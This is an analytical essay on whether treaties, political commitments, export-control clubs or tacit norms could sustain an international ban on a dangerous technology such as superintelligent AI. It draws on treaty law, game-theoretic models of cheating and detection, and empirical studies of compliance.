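# Can nonbinding international arrangements sustain a ban on a dangerous technology?

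## Treaties, political commitments, export-control clubs and tacit norms

States restrict dangerous technologies in several ways. Some have signed treaties, like the 1963 agreement by which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Governments have also made promises that they did not intend as law, agreed on which exports to control, and refrained from using certain weapons without negotiating an agreement. Some scientists and politicians now want governments to forbid the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A treaty would be the most familiar way to do this, but treaties between rival powers are hard to conclude. Whether a nonbinding ban could hold depends first on what legal force contributes.

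### What makes an agreement binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) gives the standard definition of a treaty. Under Article 2, a treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. LegaCarta's online database entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes the convention as a codification of customary law, the rules that states already followed as binding before they were written down. Its main provisions therefore matter even to the United States, which signed the convention in 1970 but has never ratified it.

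An agreement falls under international law if the states that make it intend it to. Governments sometimes call a document a "memorandum of understanding" to keep it out of treaty law, but the label is not decisive. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice held that one such memorandum was a treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, has been studying how to recognise a nonbinding agreement. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented five draft conclusions on this in June 2026. Under the draft, a clause expressly denying legal force is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended, but it may not be if the rest of the text contradicts it.

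When an agreement does not say whether it is legally binding, experts disagree about its status. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe binding force as the default for significant agreements between states, whereas some members of the Commission would infer nothing from the omission. A promise that states do not intend as law is a political commitment, and governments that want one are safer saying so in the text.

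Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so (Article 27). Article 60 lets them respond to a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty among many states, the remaining parties may do the same if they agree unanimously, and a state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party may also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as when one state's secret arsenal endangers all the states that disarmed under a treaty.

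The injured state can go further and break other legal promises it has made to the offender. Such an act, called a countermeasure, would normally be illegal, as when a state freezes assets that a treaty protects, but it becomes lawful as a response to an earlier illegal act. The International Law Commission set strict conditions in *Countermeasures*, part of its work on state responsibility. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It may not use force, and its response must be proportionate and as far as possible reversible. Its aim must be to bring the offender back into compliance, not to punish it. If it misjudged the facts, it may itself be breaking the law. The Commission left unsettled whether states that the breach did not injure may also take countermeasures. This gap matters for a worldwide ban, because a violation might slightly threaten every state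 without injuring any particular one.

Breaking a political commitment is not in itself illegal, so it cannot justify a countermeasure. Other participants can still respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but legal acts such as embargoes, ending voluntary aid or reducing diplomatic contacts. They can also stop honoring the commitment themselves without invoking Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The main option they lose by not having a binding agreement is retaliation that would itself break a treaty, such as trade restrictions that a trade agreement forbids.

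Treaty law also slows departure. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then a departing party must give twelve months' notice. Arms control treaties usually do have an exit clause. According to Abbott and colleagues, most repeat the wording of the 1963 test ban, which lets a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States invoked such a clause in December 2001 and left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences six months later. Governments can abandon a political commitment immediately, unless they have promised to give notice.

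Treaties usually have no court or police force to enforce them. Under the United Nations convention on the law of treaties, a party that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others and normally wait three months. If another party objects and twelve months of diplomacy fail, either side can start a conciliation procedure, but its findings are not binding. The International Court of Justice has a role under these rules only if the dispute concerns a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, like the prohibition of genocide, that no agreement can override. The UN Security Council can do more. It imposed inspections and weapons destruction on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a step. Abbott and colleagues observe that virtually no international institution would qualify as law if law required a coercive sovereign. They leave open whether binding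 agreements lead to different behaviour from nonbinding ones when no strong third party enforces them, but they take governments' careful choice of wording as a sign that governments think so.

A treaty that a state has signed but not ratified falls between a binding treaty and a political commitment. Many treaties require both steps, and ratification establishes the state's consent to be bound. Between the two, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The best-known case is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States and China have signed but not ratified. The duty is limited because a signatory can end it with an announcement, and it does not by itself include the treaty's detailed obligations.

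### The other three forms

The 1975 Helsinki Final Act is the standard example of a political commitment. Thirty-five European and North American states promised, among other things, to respect one another's borders, and specified that the document could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

In an export-control club, supplier states informally agree on common lists and guidelines, which each state applies through its own export licences. The Australia Group covers materials useful in chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses. The members' commitments to one another are political and not binding under international law, but a company that ships a listed item without a licence breaks its own country's law. Fife points out that a nonbinding agreement between states may still have binding effects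 inside them.

A tacit norm is a shared expectation of restraint that does not rest on a negotiated agreement. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear-armed states have not joined any treaty that forbids it outright.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

People often speak of "hard" and "soft" law as if the only question were whether a text is binding. Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers that included Duncan Snidal, split the question into three. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how far states have given third parties, such as courts or international agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. Each can vary without the others, and hard law is high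 on all three or at least on obligation and delegation. The group rated a range of arrangements:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the 1992 UN plan on environment and development | Low | High | Moderate |
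| Helsinki Final Act | Low | High | Low |
| Cold War spheres of influence | Low | Low | Low |

The Cold War arms control treaties, which most people would call hard law, gave almost no authority to anyone but the two parties. Some binding texts are also too vague to police. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarmament, so the nuclear powers can argue indefinitely that they are complying. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no international inspectors. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal consisted of political commitments, yet it set numerical limits on uranium enrichment, which international inspectors monitored.

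*The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision and delegation can work against each other. The more exactly states write the rules, the less they leave for a third party to decide. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for specific definitions of each offence to avoid giving the court broad authority. An exact rule also does not always demand more than a loose one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. Telling them to "drive slowly" may slow them down, but a 55-mile-an-hour limit will not.

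### What a ban can forbid

Bans also differ in what they prohibit. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, and many of its parties lawfully kept stocks for decades afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and the other parties to acquire them. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits even the development of biological weapons.

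Violations generally get harder to detect as a ban moves from use to transfer, possession and development. Use usually has victims. A transfer involves a second party and often a border, so a shipper, a customs officer or a rival supplier may notice it. A stockpile can sit in one country's warehouse, where outsiders need satellites, informants or inspectors to find it. Development may involve only some people and equipment in a laboratory that also does permitted work. There are exceptions. Seismometers on other continents can detect an underground nuclear test, which is part of development, while investigators may never trace a poisoning or a cyberattack, which are forms of use. A ban on superintelligent AI would be a ban on development, so violations would be among the harder ones to detect.

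### When a ban counts as holding

A ban is sustained if the parties with the means and motive to break it refrain for as long as the danger lasts. By this standard, restraint by states that could not have built the technology or never wanted it does not count, and a ban that works for fifteen years fails if a major party then lawfully withdraws.

Counting compliant states would make these arrangements look much more successful. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) distinguishes compliance, conduct that matches a rule, from effectiveness, the change in conduct that the rule causes. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect but the quotas changed little. Even the records were unreliable, since evidence later emerged that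 the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution fell, which brought them into full compliance with many environmental treaties without any effort. Raustiala puts much of the membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same class, because the treaty forbids many states from building weapons they were not building anyway.

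An agreement can also change states' behavior even when compliance is poor. A state that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by a third has broken its promise, but it has changed more than a state that kept a promise to continue what it was already doing. This is less reassuring for a ban on something that a single violator could build alone. Restraint also doesn't prove that the agreement caused it, since a government may hold back only because it fears an enemy's missiles.

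The third concept is depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define it as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they suggest estimating it from conditions when the states signed, or from the trend before the treaty. They were answering scholars who had found that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement. They reply that states tend to choose treaties they can keep, so high compliance doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who supports cutting an orchestra's rehearsals by three quarters, and who concludes that rehearsals are useless because the orchestra plays no more wrong notes than one in a rival district. The orchestra may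 have switched from Mahler to Haydn, who is easier to play.

A simple model shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff. They agree on equal cuts, but each can gain for a while by cheating. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment that deters cheating, a return to high tariffs for some number of periods, must get longer. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

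Downs and colleagues assume that the cheated state will still be able to retaliate in the next period, and that retaliation will hurt. This is reasonable for tariffs, but much less so for a weapon or an AI system that might give its owner a decisive lead. The worry there is breakout, in which a state moves from compliance to possession before others can react. After that, nobody may be able to punish it.

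## Why states keep promises that are not legally binding

Before a breakout, other states can still react, so a promise may hold because each party would lose by breaking it. The parties usually have to impose that loss themselves, whether the promise is a treaty or a political commitment. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) describes both kinds as self-enforcing, meaning that they last as long as each party thinks it gains more by staying in than by leaving. Five motives can lead a party to stay in, and a treaty strengthens only some of them.

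### Coordination and reciprocity

Some promises need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives the example of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a nonbinding agreement in which 27 states harmonise their inspections of ships for pollution and safety. The choice of an Olympic host is similar. Countries compete to hold the Games, but once the International Olympic Committee has picked a city, the losers do not stage rival ones. Legal form does not affect compliance in such cases, so officials can choose whichever form is easier to conclude. This is often a nonbinding text, because specialists can agree to it without the clearances a treaty needs. A treaty can still offer protection if states suspect that one of them will later have a reason to cheat. A ban on a dangerous technology would be this easy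 to keep only if every government able to build it preferred to go without it as long as the others did, and each knew this about the others.

Reciprocity works equally well with or without a treaty. Each side makes sacrifices for the other and stops if the other stops. Guzman and Meyer credit reciprocity with a century of compliance with the 1909 treaty on the waters that Canada and the United States share. For several years, it also kept Washington and Moscow within the limits of SALT II, a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that the United States never ratified.

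Reciprocity has weaknesses that a treaty does not fix. It fails when one side decides that it would be better off if both stopped complying, or when the violator would not mind others responding in kind. For example, a government that convicts people under retroactive criminal laws will not care if other governments start doing the same to their own citizens. In a large group, the threat to respond in kind is hard to believe, because dozens of countries would not resume polluting over one small country's breach. Under a ban on a dangerous technology, the other parties could respond in kind only by building what they had agreed was too dangerous to build. Frightened rivals might do it anyway, but that would end the ban.

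Reciprocity also requires the parties to agree on what counts as a breach. Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, warns that vague rules can trap states in rounds of mutual punishment. For example, the nonbinding Proliferation Security Initiative urges states to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. On Verdier's reading, Russia and the United States seemed to agree about shipments to Iran and North Korea, but left open what to do about shipments to Pakistan or Syria, or about a foreign ship on the high seas. Drafters can write more precise rules without a treaty, as they did in the detailed but nonbinding Helsinki Final Act.

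### Reputation

Legal form matters more for reputation. Lipson thinks it is misleading to call any international agreement binding, since no outside power enforces it. In his view, governments call their promises binding to signal that they are serious, and so stake their reputation on them. Guzman and Meyer agree that a treaty is the most solemn promise a state can make, so a state that breaks one loses more credibility. Future partners may ask for more in return for their own promises, or refuse to deal with that state.

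According to Lipson, whether the threat of this loss deters a breach depends on the immediate gain from breaking the agreement, the future benefits the violator would forfeit and the expected damage to its reputation. That damage varies. A violation that nobody sees does none, and other governments may excuse one if the terms were ambiguous or someone else cheated first. Some governments have little reputation to lose, or see no use for a better one. In the nineteenth century, states that had defaulted on foreign loans tended to settle with their creditors when they wanted to borrow again. In the late 1970s the United States went to some trouble to repair its reputation. President Carter had first supported and then opposed new neutron weapons for NATO, embarrassing the European leaders who had defended them in public. His administration then held to its next plan, for Pershing II missiles,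 despite growing protest.

Scholars also disagree about how far a bad reputation spreads. Guzman and Meyer list two open questions: whether a state has a single reputation or a separate one for each subject and partner, and whether the reputation belongs to the state or to the current government. If breaching an arms agreement does not affect trade talks, or a new government starts with a clean record, the extra harm a state suffers by breaking a treaty is smaller than it looks.

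Reputation also restrains governments least when the stakes are highest, because its benefits come over years and a government facing war or economic collapse cares less about the distant future. Lipson finds it paradoxical that states use treaties to seal wartime alliances, since treaties are least reliable in war. Iraq and Iran agreed in 1975 that their frontiers were "inviolable, permanent and final", and Saddam Hussein later declared the agreement void. Guzman and Meyer accept that even the prospect of a total loss of reputation may not prevent a breach. A government is most likely to consider breaking a ban on a powerful technology in such a crisis, when putting the ban in a treaty would add the least restraint.

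### Retaliation and domestic pressure

Retaliation usually hurts the state that carries it out as well as its target, so in a large group each state would rather leave it to others. Legal form determines which responses are lawful, because only an earlier illegal act can justify a countermeasure. A treaty can also set out a procedure for retaliation. The World Trade Organization can allow an injured member to withdraw trade concessions worth as much as those it lost, but only to end a continuing violation. Most treaties provide no sanctions. Koremenos, in *What's left out and why?*, treats punishment as a separate choice from legal form, since states may leave it informal even in a formal treaty.

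States can also threaten retaliation to support an informal promise. Early in the Cold War, West European governments reluctantly agreed to help the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but they insisted on secrecy because the embargo was unpopular at home. Congress did not know they were cooperating, and in 1951 it passed a law to cut off aid to allies that refused to help. Lipson cites this as an example of the confusion that secret agreements cause, but it also shows a powerful state threatening to punish its allies over an embargo that rested on no treaty. Retaliation requires a state that is able and willing to bear the burden, and a treaty cannot guarantee that there will be one.

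Domestic pressure depends more on legal form, at least in some countries. When a legislature debates a treaty, other governments learn how much support it has, and the officials and campaigners who fought for it may defend it later. A government that avoids the debate gives up this support. For these reasons, advocates often insist on a treaty. According to Guzman and Meyer, Raustiala has argued that domestic groups believe binding agreements are more effective and expect more chances to influence them.

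Guzman and Meyer think this is only partly right. Authoritarian governments seldom face a legislature that can refuse them, and in Westminster-style democracies the executive usually controls parliament. Even American presidents can conclude some binding agreements without a vote in Congress. A nonbinding agreement can also gain legal force at home if a legislature writes its terms into law. The United States did this with the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. When the Bush administration wanted to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, contrary to the guidelines, it first had to persuade Congress to amend American law. Domestic pressure therefore depends as much on a country's political system and laws as on whether the international promise is binding.

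### Why governments choose soft law

If states face worse consequences for breaking a treaty than for breaking a nonbinding promise, it is odd that they so often choose the nonbinding promise. Guzman and Meyer note that General Motors would be unlikely to sign an unenforceable contract with its main suppliers, yet states regularly leave important agreements in that form.

Lipson argues that a government may choose an informal agreement to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep its freedom to renegotiate, or to reach agreement quickly. The settlement of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was informal for more than one of these reasons. Kennedy and Khrushchev had little time, so they exchanged messages in which the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States promised not to invade. A further understanding about American missiles in Turkey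 and Italy was too sensitive to include even in those messages, so the president's brother conveyed it orally.

Governments can abandon informal agreements more easily than binding ones, and a secret agreement means little to a successor government and cannot deter outsiders. Before the First World War, secret understandings between Britain and France did nothing to deter Germany, which did not know of them, and the British and French governments came to disagree about what they owed each other.

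Lipson's account also explains why the superpowers usually put arms control into treaties. Their weapons took years to build and surveillance could detect them, so each side could estimate what it would lose under an agreement over the next few years. They gave treaties expiry dates, which kept unforeseen weapons out of the agreements. Where technology changes quickly, an agreement can suddenly favour one side, so Lipson expects states to seek more flexible arrangements. Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* adds that softer agreements limit sovereignty less and make it easier for states with different interests to compromise.

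Another possible reason concerns bargaining. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models states as first bargaining over a deal and then enforcing it in a repeated game. If states care a lot about the future, enforcement becomes easier, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with the result for a long time. A deal that the parties can easily revise may therefore be easier to conclude, although Fearon's argument also implies that they would value it less.

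Guzman and Meyer reject one common explanation, that states choose soft law because they dislike risk. They point out that a flexible agreement that frees a state from its own promise also frees the other states from theirs. They offer four explanations of their own, one of which is that when states need only coordinate, compliance is so likely that the agreement's legal form hardly matters.

Another explanation is called loss avoidance. When a company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay damages, and the other side receives what it loses. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation, but no other state gains what it loses, and retaliation hurts both sides. Guzman makes the same point in *The Design of International Agreements* about other devices that make promises more credible. They prevent some breaches and make the rest more harmful. Suppose the parties together lose 10 in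 cooperation when one of them breaches, and sanctions add a loss of 2 if the agreement is nonbinding and 12 if it is a treaty. If a treaty lowers the chance of a breach from 20 to 15 percent, the expected loss rises from 2.4 to 3.3, so the parties do better without one. If it lowers the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 2.2, so they do better with one.

This argument works only if breaches are moderately harmful. If a breach causes a loss of 1,000, even the smaller reduction in the chance of a breach, from 20 to 15 percent, cuts the expected loss from about 200 to about 152. Loss avoidance can explain why governments keep banking standards informal. For a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe, the same reasoning favours a treaty, provided the parties can get one and it deters anyone.

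The delegation theory concerns rules that may go out of date. A state can break a rule secretly, hoping the others will keep complying, or openly, hoping they will adopt its new version. Soft law reduces the penalty for both. Guzman and Meyer expect states to prefer soft law when they doubt that current rules will suit future conditions, when any party could block a formal amendment, and when one state or a small group can lead the others to a new rule.

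The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India without going to the group first. Several members objected, but in September 2008 the group agreed to exempt India. The United States, a powerful member, used the flexibility of nonbinding guidelines to make an exception, but a leading state could use the same flexibility to tighten a ban when new methods appeared.

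Their last explanation covers soft law that international institutions make. Governments that want stricter rules than others will accept can settle for a vague treaty and set up a court or an agency to interpret it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that a state may use force to defend an ally only if the ally has suffered an armed attack. The ruling legally bound only those two countries in that dispute, but it has shaped how all states understand the law of self-defence. Governments that use this method give up some control, and states may leave if an institution's interpretations become too demanding.

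### The case for binding form

Verdier argues that explanations based on cost and flexibility leave out why treaties are slow and rigid. A government that spends months consulting its agencies and winning over its legislature gives other governments much stronger evidence that it means to keep its word than one that signs a memorandum.

Verdier thinks many writers give an incomplete explanation when they say that nonbinding agreements work among like-minded governments. Governments that want exactly the same thing hardly need an agreement. If their aims differ, each has to find out which of the others would cheat, and an informal agreement gives them no way to prove good faith by making a sacrifice. Cheaters may indefinitely exploit a government that cooperates sincerely.

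His solution is the freedom to change partners. If a government can leave a partner that cheats and work with another, it can risk an informal agreement without knowing everyone's motives. He shows in a formal model that the option to leave can sustain cooperation without legal commitments, but only when the temptation to cheat is mild. As evidence, he observes that great powers used informal security agreements more freely in periods of loose alliances, such as the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and the years after the Cold War, than in periods of rigid blocs.

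A worldwide ban would meet neither condition. The temptation to break it might be great, and the parties could not replace an unreliable state with a better one, because they need the restraint of every state that could build the technology. Verdier's argument is therefore a serious objection to relying on political commitments alone. However, ratification is a much weaker signal where approval is a formality than where a legislature might refuse, and some of the governments whose restraint matters most could ratify a treaty with little political difficulty.

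### A repeated game

A simple game shows how these motives combine. Its payoffs are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. Two states decide each year whether to keep a ban. Each receives C per year if both comply and D if both race to build the banned technology. A state that secretly breaks the ban receives T per year until the other detects it, which happens with probability p each year. After that, both race forever. Each state values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's. If the ban is legally binding, the violator also loses a one-off amount B on detection, representing the extra damage to its reputation and the extra retaliation that a broken treaty allows.

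A state that always complies receives C/(1 − d) in total. Call the total value of cheating V. It satisfies:

V = T + d·[p·(D/(1 − d) − B) + (1 − p)·V]

The cheat gets T this year. By next year the other state has either caught it, so that the cheat pays B and the race begins, or noticed nothing, so that the cheat is back where it started. Solving for V and comparing it with C/(1 − d) gives the condition for compliance:

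d·p·[(C − D) + (1 − d)·B] ≥ (1 − d)·(T − C)

The left side grows with the chance of detection and with what the cheat would lose. The right side grows with the temptation. With C = 3 and D = 1, the condition gives these results:

| Case | T | d | B | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinding ban, modest prize | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Binding ban, modest prize | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.09 |
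| Nonbinding ban, slightly larger prize | 7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Nonbinding ban, short-sighted government | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Binding ban, short-sighted government | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Nonbinding ban, very large prize | 50 | 0.9 | 0 | Even certain detection fails |
| Binding ban, very large prize | 50 | 0.9 | 33 | 0.99 |

When the prize for cheating is modest, legal form makes little difference. A treaty that adds a penalty of 5, as much as the cheat earns in a year, reduces the required chance of detection only from 0.11 to 0.09. Raising the prize from 5 to 7 doubles the required chance. Patience matters even more. A government that values next year at half of this year will cheat on a nonbinding ban unless detection is certain. A treaty helps only somewhat, because such a short-sighted government also discounts the damage to its reputation. A reputational loss of 0.5 a year amounts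 to 5 for the patient government but only 1 for the short-sighted one.

With a prize of 50, even certain detection does not deter cheating unless B exceeds about 32, which is more than ten times the yearly value of cooperation. Few states have lost anything close to that much by violating a treaty.

The game simplifies by assuming that the chance of detection is the same under a treaty and a political commitment. Treaties can give inspectors a right of access that governments would hesitate to grant in a political commitment. But inspection does not require a treaty, as the Iran nuclear deal showed. If negotiators had to choose between legal force and better inspection, the game suggests that in ordinary cases they should choose better inspection.

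### When the prize is decisive

Like the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the game assumes that the cheated state can still retaliate. A violator that gained a decisive military or economic lead might escape punishment. It would need future partners less, so it would care less about its reputation, and other states might not dare to retaliate. Writing larger penalties into the agreement would not help, so the ban would depend on detecting the project before it succeeded.

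This requires much better detection. Suppose a secret project takes five years and other states have an 11 percent chance of noticing it each year, which is enough to deter a cheat who wants only a modest prize. The project would escape notice for all five years more than half the time. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a yearly chance of detection of about 60 percent, or 90 percent for a project that takes only two years. Even these figures are too low if the other states need time to respond, because a warning in the last year may come too late. They would also need a way to stop the project, such as cutting off its supplies, because they could not catch up with a nearly finished violator by starting a race of their own.

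This assumes that the violator would want the technology. If a government believed that the technology would endanger its own country as much as any other, T would be lower than C. The right side of the inequality would then be negative, and the government would keep a nonbinding promise even if it could cheat undetected. How hard it would be to sustain a ban on superintelligent AI therefore depends partly on whether the governments able to build it expect to control it.

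## What studies comparing binding and nonbinding agreements have found

The game above required an assumed value for B, the extra loss that a violator suffers when its promise is legally binding. Several researchers have tried to measure what legal force adds, usually by comparing states that accepted an obligation with states that did not. Most of this work covers trade, finance and the environment, and hardly any concerns weapons. In every case, researchers have to account for states choosing their own promises.

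### The selection problem

States tend to choose promises they can keep, and they also choose the legal form of those promises. If they save treaties for promises they are sure of keeping, treaties will seem to work better than political commitments even if legal force has no effect. Treaties will seem to work worse if states save them for the problems where they most fear cheating. This second bias is plausible because Guzman and Meyer's loss-avoidance argument implies that states will want a treaty when a breach would be very harmful.

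Downs and colleagues suspected that such choices explained much of the good record of arms control. They compared the limits in the agreements that the United States had made since 1945 with what each side was already planning. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II left room for the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The later START treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, but the Soviet Union was collapsing by then, so its earlier plans were no longer a good guide to what it would have built.

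Their example of a treaty that was both deep and badly kept is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Although the treaty was fully binding, Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations and did little about the ones they knew of.

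### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

The most closely argued test of legal force concerns a currency rule. A country that joins the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may keep its existing restrictions on paying foreigners for imports, interest and other current transactions. It can later accept Article VIII of the Fund's treaty, which forbids such restrictions unless the Fund approves them. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the Fund gives no direct reward for it. The case comes close to an experiment because the same conduct is legally required of some members and only encouraged in others.

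Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied up to 133 members of the International Monetary Fund between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for other members. After controlling for economic conditions such as growth and the balance of payments, she estimated that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Because the Fund seldom punishes members, she attributes this effect to investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere if a government breaks its commitment. She also found that governments were more likely to comply if others in their region did.

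von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that the Fund's staff usually urged a country to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before acceptance. In those years, countries about to accept were statistically indistinguishable from countries that already had. Simmons had controlled for economic conditions, but nobody can directly measure how committed a government is to open markets, and that commitment might explain both its acceptance and its later conduct.

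Von Stein therefore built a model that jointly estimates which countries accept the obligation and which impose restrictions. If the model's errors in the two predictions are correlated, some hidden factor is probably driving both. She found strong evidence of this among the countries that had accepted. Once she allowed for it, acceptance made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. In her view, Article VIII mainly screened out governments that did not intend to comply, because qualifying took enough effort to deter them.

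Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that stakes its reputation on a promise will be careful about what it signs, and will also try harder to keep its word when conditions turn against it. Some of the reform before acceptance may be an effect of the treaty, if governments opened up in order to qualify. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted almost perfectly which countries had accepted, which makes the estimates reported by statistical software invalid. But most of the gap between her result and the original one came from other modeling choices, mainly how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction.

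They tried to match each country that accepted Article VIII with one that did not but had the same record of restrictions over the preceding four years and similar finances and trade policies. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of 66 acceptances, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after acceptance, countries that had accepted were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot rule out that an unmeasured difference between the countries explains the result.

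| Study | Method | Estimated drop in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Regression with economic controls | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Model that allows for hidden factors | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching similar countries | 18 points in the year of acceptance, 24 in the next |

In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the same data with models that allow for hidden factors but make weaker assumptions about them. They found both screening and constraint. The constraining effect was smaller than Simmons had estimated, but it lasted much longer. The fairest verdict is probably that legal force changed conduct, though by much less than the raw difference between 26 and 76 percent suggests.

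The screening result also matters for a ban on a dangerous technology. The serious governments differed from the others by removing restrictions before they were legally bound to. A nonbinding arrangement could set a comparable entry requirement, such as requiring a state to open its facilities to inspectors before it joins. However, an entry test cannot make an unwilling state willing, and a ban also needs the unwilling states that are able to build the technology.

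### Whether treaties achieve their aims

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and a large team gathered every quantitative study they could find of treaties among more than two countries. They searched 11 databases and narrowed 24,096 records to 224 studies, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy.

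Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues had none. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour among countries that joined it. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

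Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice found that might improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups seemed to do better, perhaps because a large conference has to weaken a text until everyone accepts it. Effects were also larger in studies that measured from signing than in those that measured from ratification or entry into force. If legal force caused the effects, they should grow when the treaty becomes binding. The IMF case offers another explanation, that governments often change their conduct before they sign.

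These results are weaker evidence on security than they look. The review excluded treaties between two countries, and therefore the main American–Soviet arms agreements. To compare studies with different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a small effect in a large dataset can score as high as a large effect in a small one. Treaties may also have an effect where the review found no measurable one, particularly in a field with few cases. The review compares having a treaty with having none, so it does not show whether a political commitment would have done better or worse.

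The result on enforcement also has a selection problem, because the states willing to accept sanctions may be the ones that care most about the goal. Koremenos's *What's left out and why?* offers a check, using a random sample of 234 agreements in four fields. Formal punishment provisions appear in 46 percent of the economic agreements, 44 percent of those on human rights, 17 percent of those on security and 9 percent of those on the environment. If such clauses were enough, human rights treaties should do nearly as well as economic ones, and in Hoffman's review they do not. Perhaps governments want to use a punishment clause when their exporters have lost money, but few gain anything by punishing another government for mistreating its own citizens.

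Counting a treaty's written clauses can also miss informal enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment provisions, even though a violator could gain a great deal. Koremenos concludes that the parties still understood punishment to be possible.

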